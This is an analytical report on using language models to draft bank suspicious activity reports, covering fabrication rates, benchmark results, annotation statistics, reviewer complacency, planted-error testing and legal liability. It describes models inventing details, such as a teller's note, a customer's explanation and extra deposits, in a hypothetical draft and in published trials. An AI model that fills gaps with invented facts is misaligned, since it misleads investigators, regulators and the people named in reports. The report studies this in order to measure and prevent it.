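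Unusual cases are harder for a template to handle. Suppose a teller had noted that the July customer asked how much cash he could deposit without a form. His question would be the best evidence of his purpose in the file, but a template with no slot for it would omit it. Omissions are already a problem in SARs. The law firm Adams & Reese writes that filings frequently lacked critical information that law enforcement could have used. A box for the investigator's own text would solve this, but it takes time to fill in.

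Upkeep depends heavily on the design. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) also had a model write the rules, but their method produced more than 113,000 templates for one dataset. Lango and Dušek needed only 16 programs for the same dataset, averaging 168 lines each. Two software engineers repaired omissions in these programs without AI assistance, nearly always within five minutes. But some programs failed on other test sets because the dates had a different format. A bank could have the same problem if it changed how its database stores dates.

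Supporters of templates can reply, as Reiss did, that the text needs less checking, which makes up for some of these drawbacks. A bank can test a template on many old cases before using it. After that, the investigator mainly has to confirm that the data are right and that the template suits the case.

Some evidence suggests that links to the data speed up checking. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people whether basketball summaries matched the underlying statistics. When readers could see which field each number came from, they took 20% less time on average, but they were no more likely to find the errors. The study's errors were all wrong values, so it didn't test whether the links help readers notice an invented conversation.

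A bank can also use different designs for different parts of a narrative. In the July case, code could generate the sentences about the deposits and the wire, and the investigator could add the reason for suspicion and anything the customer said. The investigator would write perhaps two sentences and have no model output to check.

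## How often models fabricate, and how to measure it

Checkers, templates, and having the investigator write part of the narrative all take time. Whether a bank needs any of them depends first on how often a current model with a careful prompt fabricates details. People who trust better prompts and stronger models expect a very low rate, while people who want a checker, or want software to supply the facts, expect a rate high enough to justify the extra time.

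None of the SAR trials gives a fabrication rate. The available figures come from other tasks, and they are easy to misread because researchers count different things.

### Counting errors in the July draft

The invented draft of the July 2026 case has twelve claims. Here are five ways to score it:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated details per claim | 3 ÷ 12 | 25% |
| Contradictions per claim | 1 ÷ 12 | 8% |
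| Supported claims | 8 ÷ 12 | 67% |
| Drafts with at least one fabricated detail | 1 ÷ 1 | 100% |
| Empty fields that the model filled with an invention | 2 ÷ 2 | 100% |

A bank needs the fourth measure to know whether it can file a draft unchecked. The per-claim rate is better for comparing models on cases of different lengths, but it depends on how the annotator splits the text. If the date and amount of each payment counted as separate claims, the same draft would have 19 claims, four of them fabricated, and the rate would fall from 25% to 21%. A model can also lower the rate by padding. Under the original count, adding 12 true but trivial claims, such as the weekday of each deposit, would halve the rate to 12.5% without removing any fabrications.

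A high error rate per text can result from a much lower error rate per claim. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 76% to 86% of the texts written by small open models contained at least one factual or semantic error. If each text had 20 claims and the errors were independent, a per-claim error rate of 7% to 9% would produce that result.

### How small rates add up

If each claim has the same chance p of being fabricated, and errors are independent, the chance that a draft with n claims contains at least one fabricated detail is:

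1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Rate per claim | 12 claims | 40 claims | 100 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 6% | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 22% | 55% | 87% |

A model that gets 99.5% of its claims right would still put a fabricated detail in 18% of 40-claim narratives. To keep that share below 1%, it could fabricate no more than about one claim in 4,000. Even 1% of the 4.8 million SARs that US institutions filed in 2025 would be 48,000 reports with a fabricated detail.

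Errors probably aren't independent, though. Once the July draft includes a teller's note of a visit, the customer has an occasion to explain himself, which makes the car sale easy to add. Errors are also likely to cluster in difficult cases, with several in each and none in the simple ones.

Song and colleagues' data allow a rough check of whether errors cluster. GPT-5.1, acting as an LLM judge, marked 284 passages that contradicted the input, in 93 of 240 texts. If these passages had been scattered at random within each subject area, they would have appeared in about 127 texts. Statements with no support in the input clustered less, with 80 passages in 57 texts, against about 68 expected. Four systems of very different quality wrote the texts, which explains part of the clustering, so these numbers don't prove that one error leads to another.

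For a given rate of fabrication per claim, clustering can greatly reduce the share of drafts affected. At 0.5% per claim, about 18% of 40-claim drafts would contain a fabricated detail if the errors were independent. If they always came in threes, about 6% would, though each affected draft would contain at least three. A study therefore has to report both the per-claim and per-draft rates, because nobody can reliably calculate one from the other.

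### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose a bank reads 300 drafts and finds no fabricated details. The true rate could still be about 1% of drafts, because at that rate 5% of samples of 300 would contain no fabrications (0.99³⁰⁰). With 95% confidence, a clean sample of n drafts rules out only rates above roughly 3/n. By the same standard, after a demonstration with 12 clean drafts, the true rate could still be as high as 22% (3/n gives 25%, because the approximation is poor for samples this small). Ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean drafts.

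The 300 drafts have to come from different cases. Running 30 case files ten times each also produces 300 drafts, but mostly shows how the model behaves on those 30 files. For the same reason, a bank can't treat 300 drafts with 40 claims each as 12,000 independent observations.

Comparing the fabrication rates of two prompts takes more drafts when the rates are low. A researcher needs about 200 drafts per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 20% of drafts to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a drop from 4% to 2% takes about 1,100 per prompt.

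### Deciding what counts as fabricated

All of this assumes that someone can reliably tell a fabricated detail from a supported claim. In Song and colleagues' annotation rules, "incorrect fact" corresponds to a contradiction, and "not checkable" corresponds to a fabricated detail.

The instructions to the LLM judges include an example in which the data list a woman's name, her occupation (television actor) and her birth date (18 January 1981). The text gives her birth year as 1991 and adds that she "used to be a popular Indian television actor". The year is incorrect. "Popular" and "Indian" can't be checked against the data, though "Indian" may well be true. "Used to be" falls into a separate category, misleading statements, because it suggests that she has died.

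Three researchers annotated Song and colleagues' 240 texts. The paper measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the average number of errors per system, alpha was 0.81 for incorrect facts but only 0.50 for statements that were not checkable. For individual texts the gap almost disappeared (0.55 and 0.53), so uncheckable statements may not be much harder to judge. The researchers hardly agreed on what was misleading (0.03 and −0.07), so a SAR study's main result shouldn't depend on that category.

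LLM judges differed far more. On the same texts, GPT-5.1 marked 80 passages as not checkable and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked 25. For weather forecasts, the counts were 20 and 1. Gemini marked more incorrect facts than GPT-5.1 did (371 against 284), so it wasn't simply more lenient, and it may have put some unsupported statements in other categories. Still, a study that relied on Gemini alone would have reported less than a third as many fabricated details as one that relied on GPT-5.1. Kochelka and colleagues' two judges disagreed in a similar way.

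### How well people and models mark errors

Human annotators make many mistakes too. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had crowdworkers and six language models mark the errors in 1,200 short texts. Language models, including two of the six, had written these texts from structured data such as weather records and phone specifications. Only 50 of the 230 crowdworkers who took a qualifying test passed. The researchers reviewed a sample of the marks and judged 45.3% of the crowdworkers' marks fully correct, compared with 49.5% of the models'.

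The two results are similar but not directly comparable, because half of the models' marks came from a different task, detecting propaganda in news articles. The sampling also gave rare types of error as much weight as common ones, so the figures don't show how accurately either group marked unsupported statements in particular. Some of the crowdworkers' mistakes were also minor. Of their 108 sampled marks, 17 identified a real problem but put it in the wrong category, and 31 were entirely wrong.

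Agreement was low even among the researchers. Seven of them annotated the same 12 texts, and their average F1 was 0.444, where 1 would mean that they had marked identical passages in identical categories. In such tasks, annotators disagree partly about where an error begins and ends. A SAR study can avoid that disagreement by splitting each draft into claims before annotation.

Kasner and colleagues found that the models did better with detailed guidelines. Without them, Llama 3.3's agreement with the researchers fell from 0.20 to 0.11. They also saw models wrongly report that wind-speed data was missing. Similarly, an annotator who overlooks a call note would count a real conversation as fabricated.

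Annotating 1,000 texts cost about $500 with crowdworkers and $3.60 with OpenAI's o3-mini. The study gives little reason to trust any single annotator, human or model, to measure a fabrication rate that may be below 1%, although current models are probably better annotators than the ones tested, which date from late 2024 and early 2025.

### Two annotators

The usual remedy is to have two people annotate every draft separately and then compare their results. For a SAR, their written guidelines would need to settle at least these points:

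- whether "consistent with structuring" counts as a supported inference
- whether a rounded amount counts as an error
- whether an extra deposit is a fabricated detail or a contradiction
- how to treat statements that something is not recorded
- whether an error that the draft repeats counts once or twice

Raw agreement between the annotators is a poor guide when fabricated details are rare. Suppose each annotator flags 10 claims out of 1,000 and they have 5 in common. They agree on 990 claims, or 99%, but nearly all of that agreement is about claims that neither of them flagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

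κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 98.02%, so kappa is 0.49. Kappa summarizes the result better than raw agreement does, because the two people agreed on only half of the claims each had flagged.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many fabricated details both annotators missed. If one finds 30, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. The method assumes that the annotators miss errors independently. If fabricated stock details in a SAR look so normal that both overlook them, the estimate will be too low.

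### Published rates for grounded writing

Drafting a SAR narrative is a form of grounded writing, in which a model must base its text on a source supplied in the prompt. Public rankings cover several grounded writing tasks.

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a company's documents, runs one of the best-known benchmarks for fabrication. The current version dates from late 2025, judging by its undated announcement, which calls Gemini 3 Pro "just-released". Models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Under the prompt, they may not add information or make inferences, but they may decline if the text is unusable. Vectara's own detection model then scores each summary.

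At launch, the detector flagged 3.3% of the summaries by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the lowest rate, and 13.6% of those by the much stronger Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for technical texts than for simple ones and generally rose with length.

These are shares of summaries, and they combine contradictions with fabricated details. They also include the detector's own mistakes. If the detector catches a share r of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags a share f of the sound ones, then:

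true rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose r is 90%. If f is zero, the true rates for the two Gemini models are 3.7% and 15.1%. If f is 3%, they are 0.3% and 12.2%. A small number of false alarms therefore lowers the higher rate by about a fifth but the lower one by about 90%, so the best scores on such a ranking are the least certain.

FACTS Grounding gives the model a request and a document, and requires a long answer that rests entirely on the document. LLM judges reject answers that don't fulfill the request and pass the remaining ones only if they are fully grounded. Google DeepMind (2025) published results for an updated version in December 2025, together with a separate test of facts that models recall from training. These are the scores of the first eight models in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the accompanying paper, reordered by grounding:

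| Model | Grounding | Recalled facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Across these eight models, the correlation between the two columns is almost zero (0.01). The selection may explain some of that, since the paper ranks models by an overall score that includes both. But a bank that chose o3 over Gemini 2.5 Flash because it recalled nearly twice as many facts would have got a model that stayed within its source about half as often. Many of the "hallucination rates" that developers and news reports quote come from tests of recalled facts, so they are of little use for judging how a model drafts from a case file.

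The newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) reported that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17% as of 25 March 2026. The other 24% of its answers did not necessarily contain fabricated details, because an answer also fails if it ignores part of the request.

Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, is the test closest to the case of an empty contact field. It uses 204 questions to test whether a model fabricates evidence for a metric that a long document doesn't contain. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%, and GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%, although it invented nothing in Usman's tests with free prose. With only 204 questions, a model with a perfect score could still have a true failure rate of about 1.5%.

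Expressed as failures, the rates look like this:

| Test | Date | Task | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Late 2025 | Summarize an article | A summary that the detector flags | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| FACTS Grounding | December 2025 | Answer a request from a document | An answer that is not fully grounded or doesn't fulfill the request | 25.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 63.8% (o3) |
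| FACTS Grounding | March 2026 | The same | The same | 23.8% (GPT-5.2) |
| HALC-Bench | August 2026 | Answer a question about a missing metric | Fabricated evidence | 0% (Claude Fable 5) to 18.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) |

Fabrication rates differ as much between tests as between models, so none of these rates is a reliable estimate of the rate in SARs. The large models in Kochelka and colleagues' study added unsupported information to fewer than 1% of short texts, according to the better of the study's two judges. Together, the results are compatible with fabricated details in well under 1% of SAR drafts or in more than 10%.

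Gemini 3 Pro did worse than an older, smaller Google model on Vectara's test, and worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on FACTS Grounding. These results count against the assumption that upgrading to a stronger model is enough to prevent fabrication.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a second Vectara ranking, which is closer to the SAR task because it covers data-to-text writing as well as summaries and question answering. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from documents that software looks up.) The ranking's LLM judge uses examples of hallucinations that people have annotated. A bank could build a similar judge once it had annotated SAR drafts.

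### What studies of fraud work leave out

Research on fraud and financial crime hasn't filled the gap. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, the July 2026 review that includes Co-Investigator AI, examined 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None reported the time or dollar cost per decision or tested calibration (whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right). Three included evidence from people who used or reviewed the output. Most reported accuracy on stored data, improvements from retrieving documents, or results on selected cases.

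The review identifies tests for fabricated or unfaithful explanations as one of the weakest areas. Without them, a paper can show that a system classifies cases correctly, but not whether the reasons it gives are real. This omission matters more for SAR drafting, where the text is the product, than for systems that only score transactions.

One person chose and classified the sources, and no second person checked the coding. The counts stop at May 2026, and the search for cost and speed figures was less thorough for fraud research than for content moderation. The review found little published work on fraud at banks, and its evidence on multi-step investigation comes from only three systems. A bank may well have measured its own fabrication rate and kept the result private, since the review suggests that organizations withhold details that could help criminals.

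It then proposes nine studies. One would test whether reviewers detect fabricated or unsupported explanations, and another would measure whether AI summaries make reviewers faster or more accurate. None would count how often models fabricate details when they draft from a known case file.

### A test for SAR drafting

A study designed to measure that rate could work like this:

1. Experienced investigators build 300 realistic but invented case files. Some have ten entries and some have a thousand, and they cover several types of crime. Investigators know everything in the files, so nobody has to wonder whether a call note exists in another system.
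2. Every file has deliberately empty fields, such as the branch, the customer's explanation or the recipient of a wire. For 100 of the files, the investigators also make a complete twin in which those fields contain information.
3. Some files include text written by the customer, such as a payment reference that reads "car sale". A draft may report the reference, but it may not turn it into a statement that the customer made to the bank.
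4. Four current models draft a narrative for every file, once with a no-addition instruction and once without. The rest of the prompt stays the same. The researchers publish the prompts, the model versions and the settings.
5. Investigators write narratives for some of the same files, to show how often people add unsupported details.
6. A researcher removes anything that identifies the writer, shuffles the narratives and splits them into claims.
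7. Two annotators with SAR experience label each claim as supported, contradicted or fabricated, without seeing each other's labels. A third person settles disagreements.
8. The researchers plant known fabricated details in some extra drafts. If the annotators find 45 out of 50, the study can correct its rates for the 10% that they miss.

The main result would be the share of drafts with at least one fabricated detail, for each model and prompt. The researchers should also report the fabrication rate per claim, the share of empty fields that each model filled in, contradictions, and omissions of important facts. The complete versions of the case files would show whether a model writes "not recorded in the file" about information that is there.

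This design produces 3,200 model drafts (400 files, two prompts and four models). If each annotator spends ten minutes per draft, the labeling would take a little over 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work for one person. That is expensive for a university but modest for a large bank. An LLM judge could cut the cost by screening all the drafts. People would then annotate the drafts it flags and a random sample of the rest, which is needed to show what the judge misses.

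The competing views predict different results:

| Result | View that it would support |
|---|---|
| Models invent far more in files with empty fields than in the complete twins | Training leads models to fill gaps |
| The instruction lowers the rate, but many drafts still contain a fabricated detail | An instruction alone is too weak |
| A current model with the instruction produces 300 drafts without a fabricated detail | Better prompts and stronger models are enough, at least for cases like these |
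| Every model fabricates far more often than the investigators do | Banks need to check each claim or have software supply the facts |

More than one of these could come true. For example, a model might fill gaps freely without the instruction but almost never with it. That would support both the view about training and the view that a good prompt is enough.

Invented files may be tidier than real ones, which is a serious weakness. A bank could repeat the test on closed cases with details deleted. It couldn't publish the files or the drafts, but it could probably publish the counts.

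## Whether human reviewers catch fabricated details

The authorities receive only the fabricated details that reviewers miss. Suppose a bank has a model draft 10,000 suspicious activity reports in a year, and 500 of the drafts contain one fabricated detail each. If investigators catch 80% of these details, 100 remain. If supervisors then check a random fifth of the reports and also catch 80%, they will see about 20 of the faulty reports and correct 16. The bank will file about 84 reports with a fabricated detail.

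The 80% is hypothetical, and the published accounts of SAR trials don't give a real figure. The trial of Co-Investigator AI had six investigators rate the quality of its drafts, but didn't measure how many errors they found. The evidence on reviewers therefore comes from other fields, mainly the review of medical notes, and from research on attention.

### Wrong numbers and invented notes

In the invented draft of the July 2026 case, a reviewer can find the wrong total with a calculator. The teller's note is harder to reject because the reviewer has to notice that there is no record of it, then be sure they have looked everywhere the bank might keep such a note.

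In *When the AI Hallucinates, Who Pays?*, Osterrieder and Baals base a legal analysis on this difference. They divide language models' errors in compliance work into four types and rate how easily a human can detect each. The last column below applies these types to the July draft, which has no example of the first type.

| Type | Meaning | Detectability | July draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | A wrong fact where the source has the right one | High | None |
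| Numerical | A wrong number | High | The $48,600 total |
| Fabricated | An entity, document or rule that doesn't exist | Medium | The sixth deposit, the teller's note |
| Unsupported | A claim that may be true but has no source | Low | The car sale |

In their example, which is very similar to the car sale, a model reports that a wealthy client's money comes from an inheritance, although no document mentions one. They argue that such a claim makes the file look complete where evidence is missing, and that reviewers are unlikely to keep noticing missing evidence across many cases.

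Osterrieder and Baals offer an argument rather than experimental evidence, and their four types don't quite match how hard fabrications are to catch. The sixth deposit and the teller's note are both fabricated, but a reviewer can rule out the deposit in seconds because the July file lists every transaction in one table. Having a single place to look seems to matter most. They also go too far in suggesting that detecting an unsupported claim may be "functionally impossible". A reviewer who demands a source for every sentence will find that the car sale has none, although this check is tedious and people may skip it.

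Invented conversations also look like good reporting. AUSTRAC's *Suspicious Matter Reporting* (2025), a guide from Australia's financial intelligence agency, praises a sample report for clearly describing a conversation with a customer. The customer pays in $9,500 in cash, says he doesn't have his card, and has to look up his address when asked to confirm it. A reviewer who has learned from such examples may think better of a draft because it includes an invented conversation.

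The investigator has an advantage over the supervisor because they worked the case. An investigator who never phoned the July customer will probably be surprised to read about his explanation, though one who handles dozens of cases a week may not remember every call. Memory helps less with the teller's note, because a colleague at a branch would have written it. AUSTRAC's sample has the same division, with one set of comments from frontline staff and another from the compliance team.

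### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Researchers use the term "automation complacency" for the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually reliable. Aviation researchers studied it long before language models existed. Wright (2026), in *The silent threat of AI complacency*, quotes a study in the *Journal of Service Management* that defines complacency as an employee's tendency to neglect checking AI output "even when errors are present".

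Reviewers get less practice at finding errors as drafts improve. Someone who reads 500 drafts a year will come across about five with a fabricated detail if 1% of drafts contain one, and about one every two years if 0.1% do. Patrick Hall of George Washington University says in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* (June 2026) that people who check something every day and never find a fault will "tune out".

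A better model may not reduce the number of errors a bank files if reviewers become less careful. Suppose 10% of drafts contain a fabricated detail and reviewers catch 90% of them, so 1% of filed reports are faulty. If a new model cuts the fabrication rate to 2% but reviewers catch only half, 1% are still faulty. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has shown that reviewers' attention to suspicious activity reports falls this steeply. But because detection could fall, the bank has to measure it again after upgrading the model.

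Leigh Coney, a consultant whose paper American Banker summarizes, adds that expertise can make the problem worse. Experts assess work quickly by recognizing patterns such as the right structure, a professional tone and a plausible conclusion. Language models are very good at producing these, so their drafts can look acceptable without closer analysis.

Some bankers worry that reviewers will defer to AI software instead of using their own judgment. The compliance software company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework, and 34% chose this tendency, known as automation bias, according to American Banker. Another 27% chose misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% the use of unapproved AI tools. The survey measures opinion, and a third of respondents is far from a consensus. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer points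 out that the top two answers are connected, because employees who are rewarded for speed will probably accept what the AI produces.

Written explanations may make reviewers more likely to defer to AI. Pan (2026), a blogger, summarizes a 2024 Harvard Business School experiment with 228 evaluators. Those who saw AI recommendations with explanations agreed with the AI 19 percentage points more often than a control group did, and narrative rationales added another 5 points. This doesn't show that the evaluators missed errors, since the recommendations they agreed with may have been good. The finding is still a concern for SARs because a SAR narrative is a written rationale for suspicion.

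How a company describes its software may also affect how carefully people review its output. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, reports research by the consulting firm BCG which found that people work more carelessly when their company presents AI as an employee, and blame the AI for mistakes. A bank that calls its drafting tool a "digital investigator" could encourage the human investigator to treat the draft as a colleague's finished work.

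### What reviews of medical notes show

Like investigators, doctors who use AI to draft notes receive a fluent account of an event, compare it with what they know, and sign it. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes notes from recorded consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If these are shares of notes, reviewers fixed about seven in every eight faulty notes, but about one note in 13 still had a clinically significant error.

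This is decent evidence that review works, and it rules out the possibility that people simply approve whatever they are given. It probably overstates how well reviewers would do with SAR drafts, because speech-recognition errors often make no sense in their sentences, while fabricated details usually fit. Errors were also common in those notes, so reviewers had good reason to stay alert.

The same review notes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, because the reader has to recognize what is absent. A fabricated conversation is an addition, but it poses a similar problem because the reader has to notice that no record supports it.

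Doctors who took part in a simulation of AI-drafted ward notes seem to understand that they have to check the drafts. One of them says in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* that "you need to go back and review everything" before using a note. But the trial was short, and complacency develops over months of good drafts, so their attitudes at the start are weak evidence of how carefully they will read later.

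Larger pilots often can't measure how well reviewers detect fabricated details. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a drafting tool for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. They evaluated 356 of the notes for hallucinations, omissions, material included by accident, and bias, and rated how much harm each error could do. This is a sensible way to monitor a tool, but the physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so a note would count as free of hallucinations if its reader missed them.

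### Planting errors

Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing where the errors are. Coney recommends that companies periodically insert errors into AI output, record whether reviewers find them, and share the results anonymously with the team. He also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency.

At a bank, such a test could work like this:

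1. A small team takes drafts that two people have already checked against the case file.
2. It adds one error to some of them. The errors should include wrong totals, extra transactions, invented notes and invented conversations.
3. The drafts go into the investigators' normal queue.
4. The team records which errors the investigators correct, separately for each type.
5. Software prevents anyone from filing a draft with a planted error, whether or not the investigator found it.

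The last step is essential, because otherwise the test could send the authorities a false statement that the bank had written deliberately.

An average over all types of fabricated detail would hide the most important result, which is how much detection rates differ between types. If investigators found 38 of 40 wrong totals and 18 of 40 invented conversations, the overall rate would be 70%, but the separate rates would be 95% and 45%. Small samples also make each rate imprecise. If investigators found 30 of 40 invented conversations, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%.

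People who know a test is running will probably read more carefully, so the measured detection rate may be too high. Frequent planting also makes errors more common, which changes the conditions that cause complacency. This is a flaw in a research study, but it may help a bank, since investigators who regularly find planted errors have a reason to keep looking.

The basketball test by Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also used known errors, but none of them was an invented event.

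American Banker lists other remedies from Coney, such as rotating reviews between teams, appointing a weekly "AI skeptic", and bringing in outsiders who aren't used to the tool. Hall thinks people stay attentive when they feel the software is helping them with their own work. If he is right, having investigators write the reason for suspicion themselves, as some template designs allow, could lead them to check the rest of the report more carefully. None of these remedies comes with a measured effect on how well reviewers catch fabricated details.

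### When a draft plus a full check saves time

Writing for Hummingbird, Reiss argued that checking every detail in a model-drafted report would take longer than writing the report by hand. A bank can estimate the few quantities that determine whether he was right.

An investigator who writes by hand has to look up each fact and then put it into words. An investigator who checks a draft also has to look up each fact, but the words are already there. If looking up a fact takes equally long in both cases, the time saved is:

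n × w − (s + k × m + f)

Here n is the number of claims the narrative needs, and w is the time to write one claim. The bracket contains the extra work the AI creates, where s is the time to set up and run the model, k is the number of invented events, m is the time to establish that an event has no record, and f is the time for corrections.

Suppose w is one minute, s is two minutes, m is five minutes, and corrections take three minutes when there are any.

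| Case | Writing time avoided | Extra time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July case, draft without errors | 9 min | 2 min | AI saves 7 min |
| July case, with the teller's note and the car sale | 9 min | 15 min | AI costs 6 min |
| 100 claims, with two invented events | 100 min | 15 min | AI saves 85 min |
| The same, but each lookup takes a minute longer | 100 min | 115 min | AI costs 15 min |

The values are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. The AI saves little writing time on a short narrative, so one or two invented events can cancel the benefit. On a long narrative it saves time overall if the investigator can quickly find the record behind each sentence. That may not be possible in a case with thousands of transactions, because an investigator checking a sentence has to search for the record, which someone writing the sentence would already have. Most of this searching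 is unnecessary if the draft cites its entries. The AI saves almost no time on parts where the investigator would otherwise just paste in a list of transactions.

Hall gives an extreme hypothetical example in American Banker, in which a model prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person then spends 11 hours verifying them. He points out that companies have a commercial reason to report the drafting time and leave out the verification time.

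*For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, staff needed to edit nearly every draft before sending it, and measured time savings were inconsistent, though many clinicians felt the drafts had reduced their burden. This is a good reason to distrust opinions about time saved, including the efficiency score investigators gave Co-Investigator AI.

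An investigator can read the July draft once and sign it in a minute without fully checking it, and the bank's statistics will show a large time saving. The bank can't tell from time records alone whether a reviewer was efficient or careless.

Reviewers also face a high volume of reports. Butler (2026), in *More SARs, not better ones*, writes that the largest US institutions file more than 500 SARs a day. If a full check takes 20 minutes, checking 500 reports takes about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 full-time reviewers. Butler expects AI to let a small team handle dozens of cases a week instead of a handful. Reviewers would then have less time to check each one unless the bank hired more of them.

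### What the authorities have said

AUSTRAC has made the best-known official complaint about AI and SARs. The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it* (December 2025), citing *The Australian*, says officials met with several banks and urged them to use AI more carefully. The agency reportedly reprimanded one major bank in private. Its deputy chief executive, Katie Miller, said the agency didn't want a flood of "low-quality" computer-generated reports with a lot of data and little intelligence value. She added that banks might be filing large numbers of reports to avoid penalties.

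Miller complained about the volume and usefulness of the reports but didn't say they contained invented facts, so the complaint is not evidence of fabrication. AUSTRAC also does not want fewer reports from everyone. In April 2026, it criticized wealth management firms because 98% of them had submitted no reports in 2025.

AUSTRAC updated its drafting guide in the same month as the press reports. It lists the changes as clearer structure, simpler language, a new cryptocurrency example and an end to text in capital letters, which confuses the software that analyzes the reports. None of the listed changes concerns drafting by AI. Software analyzes these reports alongside human readers, partly to match names across them, so an invented name could connect a stranger to a case without any analyst deciding to make the connection.

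O'Donoghue, in *Regulators say SARs reports written with LLMs are 'more accurate'*, reports a more favorable account from Avalon Ingram, an executive at the payments network SWIFT. Ingram said that regulators were "applauding the quality" of AI-assisted reports and finding the information much more accurate. She was speaking at a webinar co-hosted by a compliance software company, and O'Donoghue names no regulator or bank. Even if Ingram is right about the reaction, someone who reads only the filed report can't tell whether the case file supports it, so regulators would probably praise the July draft too.

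According to Osterrieder and Baals, Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, tells institutions in its 2024 guidance on AI to validate a system for the specific task and to keep validating it in proportion to the risk. The guidance doesn't specify whether an overall accuracy figure is enough or whether a bank has to test for each type of hallucination. A bank could therefore report high accuracy on names and amounts without counting invented conversations.

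*With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (Law360, 2024), an article published by the law firm Jenner & Block, accepts AI for first drafts of narratives. It says US regulators expect compliance staff to decide whether to file, and it recommends reviewing narratives for accuracy, completeness and conciseness before buying a tool and while using it.

### Who answers for a false statement

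The bank is liable for reports drafted with AI in each of the legal systems that these sources cover. Law360 states that a US institution can't shift its liability for SARs to the company that owns the AI tool. Osterrieder and Baals conclude that under EU and Swiss law, the institution that uses the system carries the primary liability for all four types of error, and that using a vendor's model doesn't transfer its duties.

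They argue that the vendor may share the liability when the model fabricates something outright, which they regard as a product defect. Their main example is a nonexistent regulation that leads a bank to skip required checks. They rate the vendor's liability for unsupported claims as low. Applied to the July draft, this would make the vendor partly responsible for the teller's note but hardly at all for the car sale, although the model wrote them one after the other, probably for the same reason. A court might not find that distinction convincing.

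Osterrieder and Baals also think the law should judge a bank less strictly for missing an unsupported claim if it had reasonable procedures for checking documents. A good argument against this is that Hummingbird and the Co-Investigator team have both published accounts of models that invent customer contact, so a bank that uses such a model can foresee the error. The harder the error is for a reviewer to detect, the stronger the case for requiring the bank to add another safeguard, such as an automated check or a template.

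Part of their analysis depends on the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. They say an anti-money-laundering system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component or makes decisions that affect people. A tool that only writes up a decision staff have already made may fall outside that category. The bank's duties under anti-money-laundering law would apply either way.

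According to AUSTRAC's guide, an Australian business isn't liable for information it provides in a report in compliance with its obligations. Courts generally can't admit these reports as evidence, except in certain proceedings, including those over false or misleading information. A report with an invented conversation could therefore become evidence against the bank that filed it. It is less clear how these rules would apply if nobody at the bank knew the conversation was invented.

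Neither Law360 nor Butler describes an enforcement case about an invented narrative. Law360 mentions fines of about $3 billion against TD Bank in 2024, partly for willfully failing to file SARs on $1.5 billion of transactions, and an action against Wells Fargo over SAR filing failures. Butler writes that enforcement has consistently concerned missed or late reports. Jim Richards, who formerly ran Wells Fargo's anti-money-laundering program, tells her that nobody has ever got into trouble for filing too many. According to Law360, regulators do fault institutions for poor narratives, but its examples are missing information and missing parties.

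Even if no such case existed anywhere, that would be weak evidence that fabricated details are rare. The subject of a SAR never sees it, and the police don't have the case file. An examiner who compares a narrative with the bank's records could find a fabricated detail, but would face the same difficulty as the bank's own reviewers. A bank that knows regulators punish late and missing reports has a much stronger reason to file quickly than to spend another ten minutes looking for a teller's note.
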